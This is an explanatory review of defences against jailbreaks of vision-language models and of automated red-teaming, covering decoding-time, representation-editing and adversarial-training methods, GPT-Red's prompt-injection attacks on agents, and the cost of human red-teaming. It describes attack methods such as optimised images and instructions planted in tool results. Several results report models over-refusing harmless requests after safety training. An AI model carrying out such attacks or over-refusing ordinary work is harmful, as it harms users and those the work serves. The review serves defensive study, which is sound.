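Their argument concerns the order of moves. Safety training prepares the model for a fixed distribution of prompts, and an attacker can then search for a prompt that defeats the finished model. At inference time, the attacker has already chosen a prompt, so the defence only has to respond to that one. If V is the safety of the outcome, π the defender's policy and p the attacker's distribution of prompts, a basic result of game theory says that

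max over π of (min over p of V) ≤ min over p of (max over π of V)

The defender commits first in the left expression and replies to the attacker in the right one, which can't leave the defender worse off. (The paper assigns the two expressions the other way round, but its argument in words requires this order.) Developers also fix the rule for responding in advance, which reduces this advantage. An adaptive attacker can search for prompts that beat the rule and so move last again.

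The method itself, called Immune, changes the probabilities of the next token. Let s be the prompt and the answer so far, z a possible next token, and π_safe the model's own distribution over tokens. Q(s, z) is the expected safety reward of the complete answer if the model writes z and then continues normally. Immune chooses the distribution π that maximises

E[Q(s, z)] − α · KL(π ‖ π_safe), with z drawn from π

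The first part favours tokens that lead to safe answers. The second penalises departures from what the model would have written anyway, and α sets the size of the penalty. The solution has a simple form:

π*(z | s) = π_safe(z | s) · exp(Q(s, z)/α) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose only two tokens are possible. One begins a harmful answer and has probability 0.8 and expected reward 0. The other begins a refusal and has probability 0.2 and expected reward 2. With α = 1, the probability of the refusal rises to 0.2e² / (0.8 + 0.2e²), or about 65%. With α = 0.5, it rises to about 93%.

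In practice, Immune scores only ten tokens that the original model proposes at each step. If all ten lead towards a harmful answer, Immune has no safe token to choose.

### What Immune's theorem guarantees

Ghosal and colleagues prove a limit on how much safety an attack can cost. They define the gap as the expected reward of an ideally safe policy on ordinary prompts minus Immune's expected reward on adversarial prompts, and show that

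gap ≤ R_max · √KL(p₀ ‖ p_adv) + α · KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_safe)

R_max is the highest possible reward, p₀ and p_adv are the distributions of ordinary and adversarial prompts, and ρ* and ρ_safe are the distributions of complete answers from the ideal policy and the original model. The proof splits the gap in two by considering how the ideal policy would perform under attack. The first term comes from the reward the ideal policy loses when the prompts become adversarial, and the second comes from the remaining difference between the ideal policy and Immune. Immune's rule maximises reward minus the KL penalty, so the ideal policy cannot beat it by more than the penalty the ideal policy would incur.

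The theorem guarantees a small loss if attacks resemble ordinary prompts and the model is already close to ideal. The guarantee is much weaker against a strong attack. The first term doesn't depend on Immune, and it grows as the attacker moves away from ordinary prompts. If rewards run from zero to R_max, a KL divergence of 1 already makes the bound equal to R_max, the largest possible loss. The second term compares answers under attack, so it may also be large when protection matters most, because a successful jailbreak has pushed the model away from safe answers.

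The guarantee also applies to the reward model's score, which can differ from actual safety. Ghosal and colleagues accept that the reward model is probably imperfect and open to attack. They add that the theorem makes an assumption about the kind of adversarial prompt that their experiments don't. The theorem therefore helps explain why the method might work, but the evidence that it works has to come from the experiments.

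Those experiments show large but uneven gains. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent on JailbreakV-28K, a benchmark that combines text jailbreaks with various pictures. AdaShield is a rival defence that adds a safety instruction to the prompt.

| Model | Unprotected | AdaShield | Immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 60.3 | 19.2 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.4 | 12.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 23.0 | 15.9 | 8.6 |
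| MiniGPT-4-7B | 67.2 | 32.2 | 18.3 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 70.6 | 50.6 | 32.9 |

The researchers sampled three answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful, which is a strict test. The abstract's claim that Immune reduced attack success on LLaVA-1.6 "by 57.82%" refers to percentage points. With Immune, about a third of attacks on the larger MiniGPT-4 still succeeded, and another inference-time defence, CoCA, did almost as well at 33.2%. Immune hardly changed the models' usefulness, as their average score on the MM-Vet benchmark was 33.75, compared with 34.07 for the unprotected models.

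The researchers also compared training with decoding using the same preference data. Training Qwen-VL on the preferences reduced attack success from 23.0% to 18.1%. Using the trained model only to supply rewards for steering the original model reduced it to 15.3% or 12.1%, depending on the decoding method. This is a fairer test of inference-time defence than a comparison with a different dataset, and decoding did better. But the steering needed a model already trained on the preferences, so it still required collecting them.

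### Editing the model's internal vectors

Two methods from 2026 change the vectors inside the model rather than the prompt or the output probabilities. They are based on different explanations of why pictures weaken safety.

*Risk Awareness Injection* attributes the failure to warning signs in a picture that are too weak for the language model to notice, and its method, RAI, strengthens them. RAI takes a list of words for unsafe concepts, such as "violence", and looks up the model's own embedding u_k for each. It then measures the cosine similarity s_k between every image vector h and every u_k. Where the similarity exceeds a threshold τ, it moves the image vector towards the unsafe word:

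h′ = h + Σ s_k · u_k/‖u_k‖, summed over the words with s_k > τ

The defence changes some of the image vectors once, before the model starts to answer. Changing between 0.5% and 1% of them was enough to be effective, and changing more damaged the model's perception without making it much safer.

On JailbreakV-28K, RAI reduced the average attack success rate from 49.2% to 2.8% on LLaVA-1.6 and from 18.8% to 2.6% on the much newer Qwen3-VL-8B. MM-Vet scores fell by no more than 0.4 points.

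The paper's results on MM-SafetyBench are less trustworthy. In almost every column, each rival defence's attack success rate is a fixed percentage of the unprotected rate: 90% for CoCA, 92% for ECSO, 45% for AdaShield and 30% for ShiftDC. RAI's own results on one model, DeepSeek-VL, show the same pattern, at 15.3%. Separate measurements would almost never produce such constant ratios, so the table cannot support the claim that RAI beats these defences. The JailbreakV-28K results don't have this pattern, but they come from the same paper and need independent replication.

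Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that the model detects the harm but fails to act on it. They found that harmful answers often include warnings about danger or illegality, and that simple classifiers could use the model's internal vectors to distinguish harmless requests, harmful requests it refused and harmful requests it answered. If the model had mistaken the harmful requests it answered for harmless ones, the vectors should not have separated so cleanly.

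Their defence, JRS-Rem, removes the part of the picture's influence that prevents refusal. At each layer, the researchers calculate a unit vector d that points from the average refused request to the average successful jailbreak. For a new request, JRS-Rem measures how far the picture moves the model in that direction:

- shift caused by the picture: Δh = h(picture and text) − h(text alone)
- harmful part of the shift: a = Δh · d
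- correction, applied only if a/‖Δh‖ > 0.2: h′ = h − a·d

The ratio a/‖Δh‖ is usually above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless requests, so most harmless requests pass through unchanged. Everything else that the picture contributes stays in place, whereas ECSO replaces the whole picture with a caption.

On one dataset of harmful requests paired with keyword illustrations, JRS-Rem reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4%, while ECSO reduced it to 31.6%. The model's score on ScienceQA, a test of ordinary ability, stayed at 64.0 with JRS-Rem but fell to 57.8 with ECSO. Ding and colleagues, however, found that ECSO barely affected ScienceQA scores, so its effect on usefulness evidently depends on the set-up.

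Wei and colleagues calculated d from requests with openly harmful text. It also worked when the text was innocent and the harm was in the picture, but less well on some models. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered 35.3% of one set of these requests, down from 67.0%. The two explanations may therefore both be right, for different attacks. A model can hardly miss the harm in an explicit written request, but it may miss harm that appears only in a picture. JRS-Rem has no effect on text-only attacks, because without a picture there is no shift to remove.

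### What data the methods need

The five methods all avoid retraining the model that they protect, but they depend on different materials.

| Method | What the developer has to supply | What it takes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| ECSO | Three prompt templates | The model's existing safety training |
| ETA | A list of unsafe categories, an opening phrase and two thresholds | CLIP and a reward model |
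| Immune | Two settings, α and the number of candidate tokens | A reward model trained on at least four preference datasets |
| RAI | A list of unsafe words and a threshold | The model's own word embeddings |
| JRS-Rem | 50 successful jailbreaks, 50 refused requests and a threshold | Nothing further |

ECSO comes closest to relying only on the model's existing abilities. It needs no access to the model's weights or internal vectors, so a customer could add it to a commercial model. ETA and Immune need no new examples from the developer, but their reward models were trained on preference data that others had collected. This still saves effort because one reward model can protect many vision-language models.

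RAI and JRS-Rem still require some of the listing of harms and attacks that inference-time defence was supposed to avoid. RAI's unsafe words come from established safety datasets, including the benchmarks on which the researchers tested it, so its results may overstate how well it handles harms that nobody has listed. JRS-Rem needs examples of attacks that have already worked, so it still relies on red-teaming, but it needs very few. Directions calculated from different random samples of 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals were all close to the one calculated from the full dataset.

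A developer may have to repeat this calibration for each new family of models. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared five defences that subtract a direction from a model's internal vectors, using 15 combinations of model and layer from four families. In 13 of the 15, the direction associated with adding a picture had an effect beyond that of a random change of the same size. But the directions for LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, the only two models whose vectors had the same number of dimensions, were almost at right angles to each other, and neither worked on the other model.

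## The case for automating the red team

VLGuard's weakest results came against attackers who repeatedly revised their prompts or optimised an image against the model's weights. Supporters of automated red-teaming blame the training data. Developers usually train on small, fixed sets of attacks, many of them handmade, while real attackers keep changing their methods. OpenAI argues that a model can quickly overfit to the attack patterns in such a set and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) makes the same criticism of datasets curated by human red-teamers.

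The proposed remedy is to automate the red team's attacks. If the automated system keeps finding new weaknesses and the model keeps training on them, the training data stays current and people no longer have to write each attack by hand.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The idea comes from research on image classifiers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) expressed it as one problem inside another:

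min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

- θ stands for the model's weights, and f_θ is the model with those weights.
- x is an input from the training data and y is the answer it should get. E is the average over all such pairs.
- δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes that the attacker may make.
- L is the loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to give the right answer.

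In the inner part, the attacker looks for the allowed change that does the most damage to the current model. In the outer part, the developer chooses weights that keep the average loss low despite such changes. In practice, training alternates between searching for a damaging change and updating the weights to resist it.

An invented example shows how training with an inner search differs from training on a fixed dataset. Suppose an attacker can disguise a request in three ways, and the loss is −log P(safe answer). The current model's losses on the three disguises are 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0, so it gives the safe answer with probability 90%, 74% and 14%. Training on a fixed dataset that contains only the first disguise would improve the model little, because its loss there is already low. The inner search selects the third disguise, which has the highest loss. If training then changes the losses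 to 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the search selects the second disguise next.

The formula also limits what the training can guarantee, because the developer has to define S beforehand. If S contains only slight changes to a picture's pixels, a low loss means that the model resists those changes. It doesn't show how the model handles pictures of written text, or harmful requests that are missing from the training data.

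### Adversarial training for vision-language models

*Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) applied the min-max idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues used with SPA-VL. The training used only 200 harmful image-text pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and 500 ordinary examples to preserve usefulness.

Their attacker is a calculation. For each harmful pair, a gradient-based search finds the small change δ* to the picture that makes the rejected answer most likely. The method, called ADPO, uses these changes in two stages. It first trains a reference model to give the preferred answer despite the altered picture. It then trains the final model against that reference, again with altered pictures, by minimising

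−log σ( β·log[f_θ(Y_p | x + δ\*) / f_ref(Y_p | x)] − β·log[f_θ(Y_r | x + δ\*) / f_ref(Y_r | x)] )

Y_p and Y_r are the preferred and rejected answers, x is the picture with its request, and δ\* alters only the picture. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the final model is kept close to the reference model. The loss falls when the final model, given the altered picture, favours the preferred answer by a wider margin than the reference model does given the original.

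The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first five rows are attack success rates in per cent, and the last two are scores on ordinary tasks, where higher is better.

| Test | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO | ADPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One optimised picture for all requests | 64.5 | 19.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| A separate optimised picture for each request | 84.0 | 76.0 | 33.0 | 0.5 |
| Jailbreak prompts written in pictures | 22.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
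| Attacks from existing image benchmarks | 55.1 | 10.3 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Text jailbreaks with related pictures | 42.0 | 27.1 | 9.6 | 0.2 |
| MM-Vet | 29.9 | 28.6 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| LLaVABench | 59.5 | 53.6 | 54.4 | 48.2 |

The second row is the best evidence for the automated approach. Ordinary fine-tuning barely reduced the success of attacks that optimise a picture for each request, while ADPO almost eliminated it. However, the test attacks resemble the training attacks, since both use gradients to optimise pictures, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one method to generate the adversarial changes.

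ADPO also made the model less useful. Weng and colleagues claim in the abstract that it outperforms the baselines in general utility, but in their results it did not score higher than ordinary fine-tuning on any of the four usefulness benchmarks for either model tested. On LLaVA-1.6, the LLaVABench score fell from 66.8 to 50.9. They suggest that adversarial training makes the model more conservative.

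The adversarially trained reference model accounted for most of the protection and most of the loss in capability. When the researchers kept an ordinary reference model and altered pictures only in the second stage, the MM-Vet score stayed at 28.9, but attacks with a separate optimised picture succeeded 8.5% of the time. Text jailbreaks succeeded 9.1% of the time, hardly less than with plain DPO.

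Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, tried to cover both image and text attacks. Their method, SafeMLLM, perturbs the language model's input vectors directly, without using real pictures or words. One block of vectors sits before the request, where a picture would be, and another sits after it, where an attacker might add text. This also reduces computation, because the search doesn't have to run the image encoder. After each attack step, SafeMLLM trains the model to refuse harmful requests despite the perturbation and to keep answering ordinary questions.

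A direct comparison of SafeMLLM with VLGuard used two LLaVA models and attackers with full access to the finished models' weights. VLGuard reduced the average success rate of one optimised-image attack only from 67% to 62%, and on the smaller LLaVA the rate rose from 75% to 88%. SafeMLLM reduced the average to 3%. An optimised text attack succeeded on average 63% of the time against the original models, 52.5% with VLGuard and 0% with SafeMLLM. FigStep, which doesn't require access to the weights, succeeded only 1% of the time with VLGuard. VLGuard's small fixed dataset was enough to defend against FigStep but not against attackers who could optimise against the model.

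Like VLGuard, SafeMLLM depends on having ordinary examples in training. Without them, MiniGPT-4-13B refused so many harmless questions that a judge model's rating of its answers fell from 6.81 to 2.10 out of 10. Yin and colleagues note that they tested only images and text, so the method may not protect against attacks that use audio or video.

The repeated searches make adversarial training compute-intensive for large models. In *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation by concentrating the image part of the training on the connector. LLaVA's attack success rate on FigStep fell from 36% to 4%, and its accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 55% to 53%. On another image attack, the success rate fell less, from 32% to 16%.

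### From calculated changes to trained attackers

A search over pixels or vectors can find the worst small change to a given input, but developers need an attacker that can write, such as another language model, to invent a new pretext or plant a false instruction in a plausible email.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that even uncensored models need training to become good at exploiting a defender's weaknesses. But if the defender never changes, an attacker can keep repeating the first attack that works. *Active Attacks* (2025) addresses this by periodically retraining the defender on the attacks found so far, so that those attacks stop working and the attacker has to look for harder ones.

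*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) goes further and trains the attacker and the defender continuously, with a single language model playing both roles. Its attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker facing a fixed defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues against sharing weights between the two roles, because training for one can affect behavior in the other. For instance, the attacker might learn to refuse to attack. The paper also notes that the two roles' goals differ but are not exact opposites, so one role's reward should not simply be the negative of the other's.

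### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red applies these ideas on a much larger scale. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it as an attacker while a group of separate defending models trained against it. Each round of training has six steps:

1. The system picks a task and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses a place in the task where the attacker may add material, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
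3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises. It then submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and the attacker earns nothing for these.
5. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
6. The system scores both sides and updates both by reinforcement learning.

The rules keep the attacks realistic. GPT-Red can alter only one tool result, such as a web page the defender reads, or a few unprotected files. Otherwise, it could win by editing things that no real attacker could reach. It can query the defender only a limited number of times and has no access to the defender's weights. However, it often gets the probabilities that the defender assigns to each token, which many outside attackers would not have.

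For attacks that use planted instructions, the attacker and defender have separate rewards, so neither gains if the defender abandons its task. A win-or-lose reward would not account for this outcome.

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. OpenAI found that a varied group of defenders, each resistant to different attacks, led GPT-Red to look for each one's weakness. To check this, researchers trained an early attacker against nine fixed models, then replayed each successful attack against the other eight. Many of the attacks failed on the other models, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each target.

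OpenAI also compared three kinds of attacker as sources of training data for a smaller GPT-5 model: a fixed model that wrote attacks from a prompt, a fixed model that could also test and revise its attacks, and a model that trained alongside the defender. The third kind made the defender robust fastest and left it the most robust at the end. This is the most direct evidence that a learning attacker is better than a fixed one, though it concerns direct prompt injection, in which a message to the model tries to override higher-priority instructions.

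Writing a realistic scenario for every attack would have required the labour that automation was meant to save. OpenAI instead converted tasks it already used to train ordinary abilities into red-teaming scenarios. These tasks include web browsing, email and calendar work, calling software functions, and programming. The system pauses the defender partway through a task and lets GPT-Red edit a designated part of what the defender is about to read. As developers add new ordinary tasks, they get new scenarios with little extra work. People still decide which parts the attacker may edit and which kinds of goal it pursues, so they define S.

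The training used roughly as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run. Automation on this scale replaces human effort with computing that few other developers could afford.

### Adding images and harmful requests

OpenAI extended the same method to pictures in two settings. In one, the defender operates a computer by looking at screenshots, and GPT-Red controls a limited area of the screen, such as an advertisement. In the other, the defender searches the web or retrieves documents, and GPT-Red can add a picture to the results or replace one. A replacement has to preserve the information the defender needs to complete its task. GPT-Red works with an image generator, and its final submission has to be a picture. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red learned to produce realistic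 pictures.

Training an attacker to use images creates additional difficulties. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes an image-editing attacker that trains alongside a vision-language defender and tries to cause mistakes in perception rather than harmful answers. Ready-made image editors often followed their instructions incorrectly and inserted the object the question asked about, which made the question invalid. The researchers had to fine-tune the editor on suitable examples before joint training could begin.

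GPT-Red also trained on content-policy jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden help from the model. A scoring guide measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful possible one. Training pushes the attacker to raise this score and the defender to lower it. The system rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material, such as requests to translate it, because the answer would tell the user nothing new.

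### Results for GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

OpenAI had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios it had not seen in training, taken from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. GPT-5.5, which had to write a single attack without testing it, was about as successful as the human competitors. GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks, and it did substantially better than both. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order.

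GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Earlier versions of the attacker had supplied training data for OpenAI's models since GPT-5.2, so the improvement built up over several generations. OpenAI measured the outcome in several ways:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the competition scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
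| Human-written attacks from the competition | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| One difficult class of direct prompt injection | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The held-out sets were demanding. OpenAI ranked one collection of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held one dataset from each domain, and all programming tasks, out of training. At the lower end of the range, nearly half of attempts still counted as failures, although OpenAI says grading errors and ambiguous cases keep some scores below 100%.

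The figure of under 4% is impressive because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, and because the test left out the additional safeguards a real product would have. But GPT-Red had also supplied GPT-5.6's training attacks, so an attacker that uses different methods might do better. The human-written attacks come from a different source, but the competitors wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt them to it.

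These are all the developer's own measurements of prompt injection. They don't measure how often GPT-5.6 answers a harmful request that comes with a picture, which is the failure that VLGuard and ECSO address. OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on multimodal environments, attacks spread over several turns, and content-policy jailbreaks. It also cautions that GPT-Red's success in the competition scenarios doesn't make it better than human red-teamers in general, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. An automated attacker can therefore also leave gaps in coverage, even though its dataset keeps growing.

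### ReSI: red-teaming and retraining in rounds

Once developers have found attacks, they have to decide how to train on them. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps. In each round, three existing red-teaming methods attack the current model, and the system keeps the attacks that succeed. It then runs small trials that combine each source of attacks with different training methods, and develops the most promising combinations at full scale. GPT-4o proposes and adjusts the combinations.

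A new version replaces the current model only if it passes three tests:

- attack success rate: ASR(new) < ASR(current)
- harmless requests answered: BC(new) ≥ BC(original) − ε
- instructions followed: IF(new) ≥ IF(original) − ε

The tolerance ε allows a small loss. The last two tests compare the new version with the original model, not the previous round's, so that small losses in usefulness don't add up from round to round. If several versions pass, the one with the largest safety gain becomes the target of the next round.

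Zheng and colleagues tested the results against X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns, which they had kept out of training. They compared ReSI with two other methods, A3 and MAGIC. A3 automatically builds pairs of harmful and harmless requests and adjusts the training recipe. MAGIC trains an attacker and a defender against each other. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

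| Model | Original | A3 | MAGIC | ReSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5 | 64.2 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100.0 | 95.6 | 78.6 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7 | 57.2 | 97.5 | 37.7 |
| Safin-1 | 64.8 | 58.5 | – | 43.4 |

ReSI reduced the average from 86.0% to 31.5%. MAGIC did as well as ReSI on Qwen but hardly helped DeepSeek, for which A3 was far better. MAGIC's results count against the claim that a trained attacker solves the problem. Training an attacker alongside the model can evidently work very well or fail almost completely, depending on the model and on how the developer uses the attacks.

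The best result among four leading commercial and open models was 56.7%, for GPT-5.6-Luna. Luna belongs to the same family as the model OpenAI hardened with GPT-Red, so strong resistance to prompt injection may not carry over to multi-turn jailbreaks. The comparison is only suggestive, because Luna may differ from the version OpenAI tested.

ReSI mostly preserved the models' usefulness. The share of harmless XSTest requests that the models answered rose by about 2 to 3 percentage points for Qwen and DeepSeek and fell by 2.8 for the other two. Ministral's score on a test of scientific reasoning also fell by about 5 points. All the safety tests used text attacks, so they don't show whether the same procedure would protect a model against attacks that use images.

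The improvement also stopped early. Safin-1 had one successful round, Qwen and Ministral had two, and DeepSeek had three, after which no new version passed the tests. Zheng and colleagues designed the system to accept more attack methods and new harmful requests, but they ran it with three methods and requests from a single dataset. Under those conditions, further red-teaming stopped making the models safer, and nearly a third of the X-Teaming attacks still worked.

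## What the human labour consists of and what it costs

Automating a red team on the scale of GPT-Red makes sense only if it saves a lot of human effort. Gou and colleagues say that it does, and that designing red-teaming queries is harder with images. How much harder depends on the task. Red-team safety training involves at least seven tasks: writing a policy on what counts as harmful, obtaining images, finding attacks that succeed, writing safe answers, making harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, checking labels, and repeating the work when the model or the policy changes.

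### Which tasks images make harder

Obtaining the pictures is the most obvious extra work. A red-teamer can type a harmful sentence, but has to find or make a harmful picture and needs the right to keep it. Photographs raise questions of copyright and privacy, and some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, is illegal to possess in most countries. Zong and colleagues avoided much of this work by taking VLGuard's pictures from five existing collections. The Flickr photographs among them already had labels for whether each one could safely be made public. VLGuard's costs don't include the work of producing those labels.

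*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes gathering pictures from scratch for BeaverTails-V, a dataset with 20 categories of harm. GPT-4 suggested search keywords for each category, people refined them, and a search engine supplied the pictures. People then filtered the results over several rounds, while the researchers adjusted the searches to balance mild and severe harms. After that, a vision-language model wrote eight prompts for each picture.

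A picture is also of little use for training if the request is just as harmful without it. Ji and colleagues sent the requests from several datasets to Qwen2-VL-7B with and without their pictures. Adding the picture raised the attack success rate from 4.0% to 10.8% on SPA-VL, whose pictures came from automated search, and from 3.6% to 27.6% on BeaverTails-V, whose pictures were filtered by hand. This suggests that filtering by hand produces better pictures, but the evidence is weak, because the two datasets were much closer with LLaVA-1.5-7B, at rises of 18.8 and 21.6 percentage points. The rise is also an imperfect measure of what the picture's content contributes, since even an irrelevant picture can weaken a model's refusals.

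Researchers have automated the writing of text for multimodal safety datasets more thoroughly than the selection of pictures. *Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists how twelve earlier datasets were built. People selected the pictures by hand for five of them. Machines generated all the text for nine, and the other three combined human and automatic writing.

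Each attempt at an attack takes longer when the red-teamer has to prepare an image as well as text, but fewer attempts may be necessary. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language model, tested by Microsoft's AI red team, that usually refused requests for illegal content in text but often complied when the instructions appeared in the image.

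Adding images probably changes the work of writing safe answers least, since most are refusals with a reason. Harmless look-alikes are harder to produce for pictures than for text, because workers have to find or edit a picture, whereas changing a few words can make a sentence harmless.

Annotators also disagree about what counts as harmful. Ji and colleagues report that annotators reached different verdicts on the same picture because they looked at different parts of it. They therefore graded harm as minor, moderate or severe, which they say reduces the inconsistency. Reviewers disagree about text as well. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had three reviewers rate 1,000 text attacks that other people had carried out. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.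 Kappa was 0.32 when they used a five-point scale and included the attacker's own rating, and still only 0.55 when they dropped that rating and reduced the scale to success or failure.

Li and colleagues' annotators agreed much more closely when scoring models' answers to RTVLM's questions, which include pictures. A similar kappa statistic, calculated after grouping the scores into low and high, was between 0.72 and 0.92. Li and colleagues had written detailed scoring criteria for each kind of question, whereas Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. The tasks differ in other ways, but precise criteria may matter more for consistent labels than whether there is a picture.

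Teams repeat all of this work. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend "break-fix cycles", in which a team attacks a model, repairs it and attacks it again until it resists a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used them on its Phi-3 language models. Repairs can introduce new risks, and the rules a model should follow change over time. Old training data may also stop being useful. The VLGuard dataset worked on LLaVA-1.5 but made a newer Qwen model refuse harmless requests.

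### Published figures for people and pay

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic give the most detailed account of the cost, but it covers only text. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, to hold short conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it say something harmful. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations and could complete at least ten conversations an hour. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Together, the two groups produced 38,961 attacks.

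At the Mechanical Turk rates, each attempt took six minutes or less and cost between $1.50 and $1.90. Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, so each success took at most about 17 minutes and cost roughly $4 to $5. A modern model would probably cost more to break, because nearly half of these attacks were on a single model protected only by a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

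The quality of the attacks also varied. About 50 people produced some 80% of them. Some workers repeatedly filled in the blanks of a template, and paying per task encourages this.

Ganguli and colleagues estimate that the crowdworkers' pay came to at least $60,000. They say that engineering time, model training and running the models raise the cost at least tenfold, so the crowdworkers' pay was at most a tenth of the total. The engineers' time is also human labour.

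Other published figures are much less complete. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a text dataset, used over 28 annotators who worked jointly with AI. Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the volume of work had made fully manual testing impractical, but they do not report hours, headcount or pay.

The main accounts of how the multimodal datasets VLGuard, RTVLM and BeaverTails-V were built list the sources, the models and the number of examples, but not how long people worked or what they earned. RTVLM's summary credits people with 2,600 of its 5,200 samples and GPT-4 with the rest, although according to the accompanying text, GPT-4 wrote some of the questions credited to people. None of these papers gives a measured cost for a training pair that includes a picture, though Gou and colleagues may well be right that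 red-teaming is laborious.

### An illustrative calculation

Invented but plausible numbers can show which tasks matter most. Let N be the number of pairs, w the hourly wage, a the minutes per attempt, p the share of attempts that succeed, s the minutes needed to write a safe answer and r the minutes needed for review. Then

cost = N · w · (a/p + s + r) / 60

If an attempt takes ten minutes and one in four succeeds, each successful attack takes 40 minutes on average. If writing the safe answer and reviewing the result take ten minutes each, each pair of attack and answer takes an hour. A dataset of 3,000 pairs, about the size of VLGuard, would take 3,000 hours and cost $90,000 at $30 an hour.

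The table changes one or more of these assumptions at a time. All its figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of running models.

| Who does the work | Hours for 3,000 pairs | Cost at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 3,000 | $90,000 |
| People do everything, but only one attempt in 20 succeeds | 11,000 | $330,000 |
| People do everything, with attempts of six minutes and 35% success | 1,857 | $55,700 |
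| A model writes the safe answers | 2,500 | $75,000 |
| A model writes the safe answers and people review one pair in ten | 2,050 | $61,500 |
| Models find the attacks and write the answers, and people review every pair | 500 | $15,000 |
| Models do everything, and people review 500 pairs | 83 | $2,500 |

Finding attacks accounts for two thirds of the original cost, so automating only the answers saves at most a third. Finding attacks also becomes more expensive as the model improves. If safety training cuts the success rate from one in four to one in 20, the next 3,000 pairs cost almost four times as much. This rising cost is a stronger objection to red-teaming by hand than the first $90,000, which a large developer could easily afford once.

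The calculation leaves out the harm policy, the pictures, the harmless look-alikes and the engineering. Judging by Anthropic's experience in 2022, engineering and computing could cost far more than the hourly pay. The calculation also assumes that every pair needs a new attack, although about a third of VLGuard's pairs are harmless.

### The strain on workers

Red-teamers and reviewers have to look at the harmful material they are trying to prevent. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that red-teamers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing content, and say teams need ways to let people step back and resources to support their mental health. They don't report how often the work harms people.

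Ganguli and colleagues measured workers' feelings. They had also interviewed professionals who protect people from harmful content at work, and followed much of their advice. Attackers could choose their own topics, so nobody had to write about a subject they found distressing. The researchers used a small group from Upwork for the riskier job of reading other people's attacks. These reviewers were paid by the hour without a quota, could preview and skip conversations, and had a shared chat channel with the research staff.

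The reviewers then rated ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The ratings averaged 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive". Several reviewers wrote that they enjoyed the work. This is encouraging, but the 49 responses came from a pool of only 15 people, and the survey was optional. Anyone who found the task distressing could have stopped or ignored the survey. The results show that a small, well-supported group tolerated harmful text, but these findings may not apply to people who work to a quota without support.

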